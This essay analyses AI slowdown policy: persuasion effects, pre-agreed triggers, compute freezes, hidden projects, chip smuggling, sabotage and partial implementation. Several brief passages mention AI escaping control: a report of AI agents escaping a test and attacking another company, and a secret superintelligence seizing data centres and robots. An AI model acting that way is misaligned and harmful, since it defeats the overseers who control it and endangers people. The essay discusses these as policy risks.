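Research on other subjects gives some idea of how long persuasion lasts. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby randomly assigned people to read opinion articles on policy. The articles moved readers' views by around half a point on a seven-point scale, and roughly half of that shift remained a month later. However, in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when people heard opposing messages some weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one.

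An AI campaign would face well-funded opponents with good reasons to make their case last. It would do better to concentrate its effort just before a vote than to build concern years in advance and hope it persists.

Support generated by real crises fades too. In Gallup's polling on guns, support for stricter sales laws rose from 43% in 2011 to 58% just after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012. By the following October it was 49%, so 60% of the increase had gone in ten months. A ten-year AI slowdown can't rely on support that fades this quickly. It would need institutions, or interest groups that profit from keeping it, to sustain it once the public loses interest.

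### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence sometimes argue that calling for one makes audits look reasonable. Researchers call this a *radical flank effect*, and it can increase or reduce support for more moderate proposals.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a movement's radical faction affects support for its moderate one. Across two experiments, 2,772 people read about animal-rights or climate movements that had both factions. When the radicals used extreme tactics, such as damaging property, people supported the moderates more because they looked less radical by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect. A bill that seeks a drastic ban through ordinary legislative means is an extreme demand without extreme tactics, so the experiments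 give little reason to expect it to increase support for more moderate proposals.

Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) report a more encouraging finding in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*. They analysed about 42,000 news articles from the years when McKibben was urging universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, and found that formerly marginal ideas such as a carbon tax gained attention as his campaign spread. Despite this attention, Congress still hasn't passed a carbon tax.

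One study measured how people feel about moderate groups, and the other tracked which ideas get discussed. A proposed superintelligence ban could plausibly give legislators something to compromise on even if it didn't make voters like auditors any better. It could also let opponents describe every safety bill as a step towards a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI may have had this risk in mind when it praised the ban's sponsors without endorsing the ban.

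### An ambitious plan, kept ready

People who expect a crisis disagree about what to do before it comes. AI Futures Project wants a complete plan available beforehand, however unlikely its adoption looks today. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends this with the example of Covid-19. Stay-at-home orders and trillions of dollars in cash payments were unthinkable in January 2020 but were policy by April. He argues that better planning in those first weeks would have been extremely valuable, even though most people thought the premise was crazy.

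Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and test such plans in war games. In a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north. The commanders dismissed the result because they wrongly assumed the Americans wouldn't know the fleet was coming, and Japan lost the battle.

The drug law supports the case for having a draft ready, but it also shows that legislators in a hurry may pass whatever draft is available. None of the six crises above produced anything like a treaty with a rival. Kokotajlo now partly regrets that *AI 2040* has almost no serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. Domestic rules are probably easier to pass than a treaty, and a government that already has working rules at home may find it easier to negotiate international ones.

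### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would hold back on restrictions and spend heavily on the government's ability to regulate later. They argue that nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do, that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A government that waited until the danger was obvious to build this ability would have to act before it knew how, and might regulate harshly without protecting anyone.

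Their list includes confidential reports to a federal agency, independent audits, whistleblower protections, and definitions that regulators can update. California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why definitions may need updating. The bill used a training-cost threshold of $100 million, but within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system.

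Winter and Bullock think almost any amount is worth spending on their policies, since the main cost is public money. They think a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be justified by a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history. In April 2026, they also called their policies more realistic than a treaty banning frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres, which they thought had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Neither has become law since, despite two frightening events.

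The main weakness of building government capacity is that leaders may not use it. Even if an agency has excellent information, the president can ignore it. Capacity is also easy to destroy. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, and the proposal was dropped after Trump revoked the order behind it. If dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, a government could still be hiring when it needs to act.

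### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Vitalik Buterin is unsure whether superintelligence is near and suggests a bargain between people who think it is and people who don't. They would agree now on signs that AI has become seriously dangerous. His tentative examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25% and something involving killer drones. If enough of these happened within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause.

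Both sides can accept the bargain because each expects to be proved right. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a slowdown without a bargain, and that with one, a slowdown happens if and only if the triggers are met. A sceptic who thinks the triggers have a 2% chance of being met sees the risk of a pointless slowdown fall from 10% to 2%. Someone who puts that chance at 60% sees the chance of a slowdown rise from 10% to 60%.

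Leaders may ignore the triggers. Zvi asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, and notes that people have ignored many things they once considered warning signs. In the example, the worried side should refuse the bargain if it thinks the chance of leaders honouring it is less than one in six, because 0.6 × 1/6 is the 10% it started with.

The record of AI companies gives some support to both views. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause before anything triggered it. OpenAI held back experiments when its Astra model might have crossed a threshold in the company's own policy. A few years ago, many people would have listed AI agents escaping from a test and attacking another company as a trigger. When it happened, the developer paused some training for two weeks and Congress passed no legislation in response.

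A trigger is harder to ignore if it is already law. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if its members couldn't agree on a budget plan. They couldn't, and the cuts began in March 2013 after a two-month delay, although almost nobody wanted them. Congress then relaxed the limits several times. An AI trigger could work the same way, starting a pause automatically unless legislators vote to stop it. Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, so the two approaches overlap.

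Choosing the triggers would still be difficult. Unemployment is easy to measure, but it might not reach 25% until long after AI systems could escape control. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research would give earlier warning, but AI companies would run most of them.

### Haste and concentrated power

Crisis laws can outlast the reasons for them. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire in 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June but made it easier for the government to declare new emergencies.

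Even the 1962 drug law has critics. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making those that remained noticeably better. Others attribute much of the fall to causes that also affected other countries.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar case against *AI 2040*, arguing that its controls on research and computing violate at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to avoid authoritarianism. He supports outside audits and would reconsider if there were evidence of a fast takeoff and loss of control. Zvi replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a world in which AI goes well by itself, and doubts that any evidence would be enough to persuade him. Naam could let others test that doubt by saying in advance what evidence he would accept.

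Buterin points out that pauses differ in how much power they concentrate. A pause in which several countries can each shut down computing for everyone is less dangerous than one in which a single government chooses who may continue. Drafters can make such distinctions before a crisis, but in the weeks after an attack, a legislature is more likely to give the president a general power and promise to review it later.

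## What happens when a strategy is only partly carried out

Governments rarely carry out a plan exactly as written. Legislators cut clauses from bills, countries leave treaties, and companies resume paused work early. Campaigners can accept half of a strategy if half delivers most of the benefit. But a strategy that needs nearly everyone to comply may achieve very little if political will falls slightly short, and could even leave people worse off than if nobody had tried it.

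### Four kinds of shortfall

Partial implementation can mean four things. Participants can be missing, as when a country with many chips refuses to sign. The rules can be weak, as when a treaty caps training runs but doesn't restrict research. Enforcement can be poor, as when inspectors overlook a data centre that the rules clearly cover. Or the arrangement can collapse early, after companies and governments have spent years adapting to it.

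The damage depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists usually assumed people's contributions to a public good add up. He illustrated the *weakest-link* rule with an island where each resident builds a sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and one hit is enough.

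Suppose three AI developers take precautions worth 9, 9 and 2. The total is 20, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9. If the careless developer improves from 2 to 4, the weakest link doubles. If the two careful developers each improve to 10 instead, the weakest link stays at 2.

Preventing a dangerous superintelligence is close to a weakest-link problem because one careless developer can undo everyone else's caution. AI Impacts (2016) describes a related category, *mutual restraint*, which countries supply by refraining from something. Its example is nuclear non-proliferation, which is difficult because many countries have strong reasons to want a deterrent. A global halt and the capability ceiling in a verified slowdown both belong in this category.

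Safety research is closer to best-shot, since one company can find a method and publish it for everyone. A lab-led plan therefore combines best-shot research with weakest-link restraint. Sabotage is best-shot because one capable government is enough. Efforts to stop chip smuggling roughly add up, since each chip stopped slows the rival a little, but restrictions on chipmaking machines can fail if one supplier country defects. Domestic pacing adds up month by month, provided it binds every leading company in the country.

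In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. That is encouraging for a halt among governments that fear AI. But a government that breaks a halt might save effort and also win the race, and an ordinary weakest-link problem doesn't include the temptation to win.

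The weakest-link rule also needs an adjustment for AI. A careless developer with ten chips is no threat today, so the rule should account for how long a small project would take to become dangerous.

### Freezing compute while research continues

Developers improve AI with more compute and better software, which here means algorithms and training data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. The rate of software progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Scher and colleagues had assumed about threefold.

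If fivefold yearly growth in compute and tenfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. With compute frozen, effective compute still grows tenfold a year. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the freeze slows progress by a factor of ln 50 / ln 10, or about 1.7.

A hidden project with 1% of the leading developer's compute needs software 100 times more efficient to match the frontier as it stood at the freeze. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, this takes ln 100 / ln 10 = 2 years. If governments also slow research to a tenth of its speed, it takes 20 years.

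| Yearly software gain | How much a compute freeze slows progress | Hidden project's wait | Wait if research runs ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 times | 6.6 years | 66 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 times | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 1.7 times | 2 years | 20 years |
| 50-fold | 1.4 times | 1.2 years | 12 years |

A halt depends most on its research ban, which is also the hardest part to enforce. A ban that works adds 18 years to the wait. If better searches for hidden chips cut the project's share from 1% to 0.1%, the wait at the best-guess rate rises only from two years to three.

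These calculations assume that software gains don't depend on compute, but they may. Previous research estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold of that when training small models. Much of the rest seems to come from a few inventions that help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that measured progress would have been far smaller if compute had not grown. If a hidden project got only the small-scale gains, it would need at least 11 years to make up its 100-fold shortfall, and a freeze would slow everyone else much more than the table shows.

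Eleven years is an optimistic figure, though. The largest of those experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a minute, and a serious hidden project would use vastly more compute. The experiments also didn't test gains from better data, which may account for most recent progress.

At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, estimates how fast developers cut the compute needed to match an existing capability. If that compute fell 60-fold a year, the hidden project would wait just over a year. The estimate is relevant because the project would also be trying to match an existing capability. But developers who catch up today can draw on an active, partly open industry and train on the output of stronger models, and a halt would remove some of that help.

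### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* gives a much longer wait. Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. A reply to *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions published the day after the scenario, quotes an estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. One branch of the scenario follows a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide.

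With 0.25% of the compute, the simple formula gives 2.6 years, while *AI 2040* gives a hidden project about ten. Part of the difference is that *AI 2040* estimates when the project could build something far beyond the old frontier. That can't fully explain the gap, because readers noticed that an unrestrained race in the same scenario reaches superintelligence about a year after the pause would have begun. They asked why a hidden project should need ten years to do one year's work.

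The race would use the whole industry's compute, while the project would have only a few hundred thousand chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the project would make discoveries more slowly. The formula assumes the project gets every improvement at the industry's usual pace, as if others were still making and publishing them. Two or three years is the better guess if outside research continues and leaks to the project, but a decade or more is plausible if the project has to find nearly everything itself.

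*AI 2040* proposes publishing all AI research, which creates a problem because a hidden project could copy the algorithms. To address this, it would let capabilities rise mainly through more compute, since a hidden project can't copy a data centre.

Limits on hardware alone wouldn't protect anyone. According to the same reply, 1.5 million H100s perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP a second, and a human brain may need only about one petaFLOP a second. On that estimate, the project would have enough hardware for more than a million brains and would lack only the knowledge of how to use it. AI Futures Project's members had differing intuitions about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain. They warn that such projects become much more dangerous if a deal starts late, when AI is already doing most of the research.

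### A halt that leaks or collapses

People disagree about whether either superpower would cheat on a halt. Some think leaders frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to run a secret project. Others think fear affects where governments set the limit more than whether they respect it, because each would still gain an advantage by going slightly past it. A secret project that needs a decade would also have to smuggle in replacement chips, since chips in constant use may last only about five years.

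*AI 2040* predicts that a strict halt would slow progress by a factor of at least 10, partly because AI research would become as taboo as human cloning. A looser halt that capped training but didn't effectively limit research would also be called a halt in headlines, but it might slow progress only by the factor of 1.7 given above.

*AI 2040* treats early collapse as a bigger concern than cheating and says a halt could plausibly fail within about a decade. Lifland estimates a 35 to 40% chance of failure within five years. If the yearly risk stays constant, that implies a 58 to 64% chance within ten years and a median life of seven or eight years. According to Zvi's account of the reasoning, people are more likely to keep an agreement that lets AI advance and pays them a dividend than a halt, which does neither.

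If a halt on AI training collapsed, companies could suddenly train with a stock of computing power they had been barred from using for that purpose, called a *compute overhang*. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through a five-year halt, the world's stock would grow nearly a hundredfold. Developers normally increase training compute fivefold a year, so they could make almost three years' worth of increases at once when the halt ended. If chip production stayed flat instead, the stock would grow five- to sixfold, enough for about one year's increase. Chips already running existing models could switch to training quickly, but chips in storage would need space in data centres, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

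Forethought calls this surplus of chips "dry tinder". It worries most about a world where scarce compute would otherwise have kept progress slow and the risk of extinction was perhaps 10%. In that world, a failed agreement could cause an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened. One could reply that the danger depends less on speed than on how much people know about alignment when the explosion starts, and that they would know more after five extra years. That reply is stronger for a slowdown than for a halt, because researchers can't study more capable models during a halt. The clearest example of a half-measure that could be worse than none is a halt that lets chips accumulate, does little for safety research and then collapses.

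### Whether a verified slowdown is robust

In comments that Zvi quotes, Greenblatt claims that *AI 2040*'s plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". He thinks verification and strong transparency help a lot on their own, and that badly executed versions can develop into better ones. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn at first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but later decided that the problem was simply hard and the plan was the best available.

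Greenblatt's claim holds up well when participants are missing, unless the missing participant is the United States or China. Astral Codex Ten notes that no other country can do much with advanced AI on its own, so the others' consent is helpful but not strictly necessary. If either superpower stays out, the plan is reduced to domestic pacing.

It would also still work with fairly poor enforcement, at least in theory. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one. If inspectors missed 5% of chips instead of 1.5%, a hidden project's wait would fall, by the simple formula, from 1.8 years to 1.3, or from 18 to 13 if research had slowed tenfold. That loss is gradual, but trust could fail more abruptly, because at some point a government that keeps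 finding undeclared chips will conclude that the other side is cheating and leave.

Weaker rules on openness may even help in one respect, because a hidden project has less to copy when less research is published, though rivals also find it harder to see what the other is doing. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full publication with three alternatives: publishing research with some parts removed, keeping algorithms secure, and banning research that needs a lot of compute. The ban needs the least access, because inspectors can enforce it with declarations and physical visits, without looking at a company's code. Governments that refuse to open their companies' research to each other might therefore have to fall back on a temporary stop to compute-heavy research, even though that is a stricter rule.

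The claim is weakest when a strategy collapses early. AI Futures Project accepts that international agreements can build up more unused computing power than domestic rules do, and says this is why it proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's data centres. If governments let computing power grow quickly but delayed the means to destroy it, the surplus would build up without that safeguard. Some critics also think a secret superintelligence would be more dangerous in an economy full of data centres and robots it could seize than after a halt, when it would have to build them itself where others could see.

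### Starting at home

AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better to begin with domestic rules and extend them to China later. China might copy the rules without a deal, and even if it didn't, its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

If China is about a year behind, American companies could work at half China's speed for two years before losing their lead. But the major agreements compared earlier took a median of seven years to enter into force, and to keep its lead that long, the United States could slow down by only about 14%. A strict domestic pause would therefore preserve the lead until a treaty takes effect only if negotiators work unusually fast.

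A fixed limit on compute for AI research would delay AI progress mostly in the early stages, when AI is less capable and extra time is less valuable. AI Futures Project still wants to try moderate rules immediately, because a government that waits for AI to automate coding might change its mind, or might not realise AI had reached that point until it was well past it.

### Chip controls with holes in them

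Smugglers have evaded export controls on AI chips for years, so these controls offer the best real-world evidence about partial implementation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, a third of China's and roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets that independently found large-scale smuggling and describes one Chinese broker who reportedly handled a single $120 million order.

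The controls still made a difference. If smuggling supplied a third of China's compute, China had 1.5 times as much as it would have had without smuggling. At fivefold growth a year, that equals about three months of growth. Perfect enforcement would have gained the United States those three months, which would have been useful but would not have replaced a treaty.

Epoch AI's median assumption is that only a quarter of diverted chips become publicly known. The known cases range from a college student with six chips to an alleged scheme involving some 80,000. Two alleged schemes, one by employees of the server maker Supermicro and one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the cases Epoch AI lists. A few well-staffed investigations could therefore matter a lot. But investigators often learn about earlier shipments only when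 they catch a repeat offender, and by then those chips are in China.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on chips and thousands of other products, had about $191 million for all its work in fiscal year 2024. Prosecutors say Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion in hardware, about 13 times the bureau's budget.

More inspectors couldn't close every gap, because some are in the rules themselves. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes one that allowed sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The official guidance that revealed it let companies keep running chips they had bought without a licence, and didn't require chipmakers to check their customers more carefully. Chinese companies can also generally rent computing power abroad legally.

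The smuggled chips matter more for a future treaty than their present effect suggests. The 660,000 chips become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows, but a freeze would stop that share from shrinking. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a government could collect them, and they would already be missing from even an honestly compiled register.

### Sabotage without a slowdown

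Sabotage can give a government time to slow its own AI development. By Lifland's figures, sabotage followed by such a slowdown is 25 points safer than a race, but sabotage without one is little or no safer.

Suppose an attack adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic war. If a slowdown follows with probability q, the expected gain in safety is 25 × q points, so q has to be at least 20% to offset the added risk of war. Leaders who have just justified an attack by the need to win may find it hard to explain why their own companies should slow down.

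A partly successful attack may also provoke another. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that states may recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, and that not knowing where that threshold lies pushes them to strike early. If an attack delays China by six months and the retaliation delays the United States by four, the American lead grows by only two months. The race slows, but each country then has good reason to hide its next project where the other can't see or hit it.

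### A lead of seven weeks

Lab-led plans fall short mainly when the lead is too small. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on its capability index in September 2026, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the two-point gap was about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering, Anthropic was three points ahead. These scores are for public models, and the companies may be further apart in private. But a company that can't tell whether it is leading will find it hard to decide how much of its lead to give up.

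Seven weeks is shorter than the shortest lead Greenblatt considers, though just above Lifland's one-month threshold for a lab-led plan. It is long enough for security fixes like those OpenAI made during its summer pause, but probably too short to find out whether a much more capable system can be trusted.

Models that anyone can download also limit how long a company can keep new abilities from the public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put these models six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks and defence in October 2026. At least in that field, even a company with no close commercial rival would have only about half a year before the abilities it was holding back became freely available.

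A small lead still has some value because safety research is close to a best-shot problem, in which the outcome depends on the most successful effort. A method that one company finds and publishes remains useful after a rival passes it. The company's restraint has less lasting value, because if it keeps waiting after losing its lead, the most capable AI will belong to someone who didn't wait.

### Benefit against degree of implementation

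The table sketches how each strategy's benefit probably changes as governments or companies carry out more of it. The shapes are judgments based on the evidence and arithmetic above.

| Strategy | How the benefit grows | Main threshold | When half may be worse than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Little at first, then steeply | The US and China both join and research slows | Chips accumulate, safety research stalls and the halt collapses |
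| Verified slowdown | Steeply once both join, then gradually | Each side can check enough to trust the other | Compute grows fast and the deal fails before anyone can shut it down |
| Domestic pacing | Steadily, up to about a year of delay | It binds every leading company in the country | It binds only the careful ones |
| Export controls | Steadily, with each chip stopped | Every supplier of key machines takes part | The rival builds its own chip industry and has less reason to bargain |
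| Deterrence by sabotage | Hardly at all until the attacker slows down too | A slowdown at home | War, while both sides race in secret |
| Lab-led plan | Steadily, with each week of lead | Enough time to finish useful safety work | A careful company waits too long and a careless one takes the lead |

Gradual strategies such as export controls and lab-led plans gain some time with almost any amount of political will, but only weeks or months even when fully carried out. A halt or a verified slowdown could gain years, but achieves little until two rival governments agree. A campaigner who expects to fall short of that agreement might reasonably choose a gradual strategy, even while believing that a treaty would be far better.

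### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Supporters of partial measures expect them to make stronger ones easier. AI Futures Project argues that early pacing sets a precedent and teaches officials how to do it well. The group would start by testing a rule that companies devote 5 to 20% of their compute to safety, partly because nobody yet knows how much of their safety work they should have to publish. Preparation could also let governments keep their AI chips running existing models under an emergency agreement with China, which might otherwise require each country to switch off most of them.

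A plan that fails could still lead to a better one. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, doubts that *AI 2040*'s slowdown would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to move to a full halt. In a small example of rules getting stronger, Illinois adopted compulsory audits after they had failed in two other states.

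The opposing argument is that a weak measure uses up the political will needed for a strong one. In Kingdon's account, a policy window can close once officials feel they have dealt with the problem. The polls are consistent with this, since most of the support for a temporary ban disappeared when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. AI Futures Project sees a similar danger in regulation, where a poorly run system of risk assessments could crowd out rules that are harder for companies to game.

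In experiments reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers concluded that the mild measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply.

Both effects are probably real, and they work on different people. A weak rule gives auditors, inspectors and engineers skills that make a stronger rule easier to run, but voters and legislators may lose interest in passing one. Measures that mostly build skills and equipment therefore seem safer first steps than measures that look like a solution. IFP proposes 23 preparatory policies chosen partly on such grounds. They are meant to be useful even if AI never automates its own research, and to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

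The climate experiments also suggest a remedy. When people learned how little the mild measure would achieve and saw the tax presented as less costly, support for the tax no longer fell and support for the mild measure held up. A legislator who wins an audit law could do something similar by saying that audits won't slow AI down, but few politicians describe their own bills that way.
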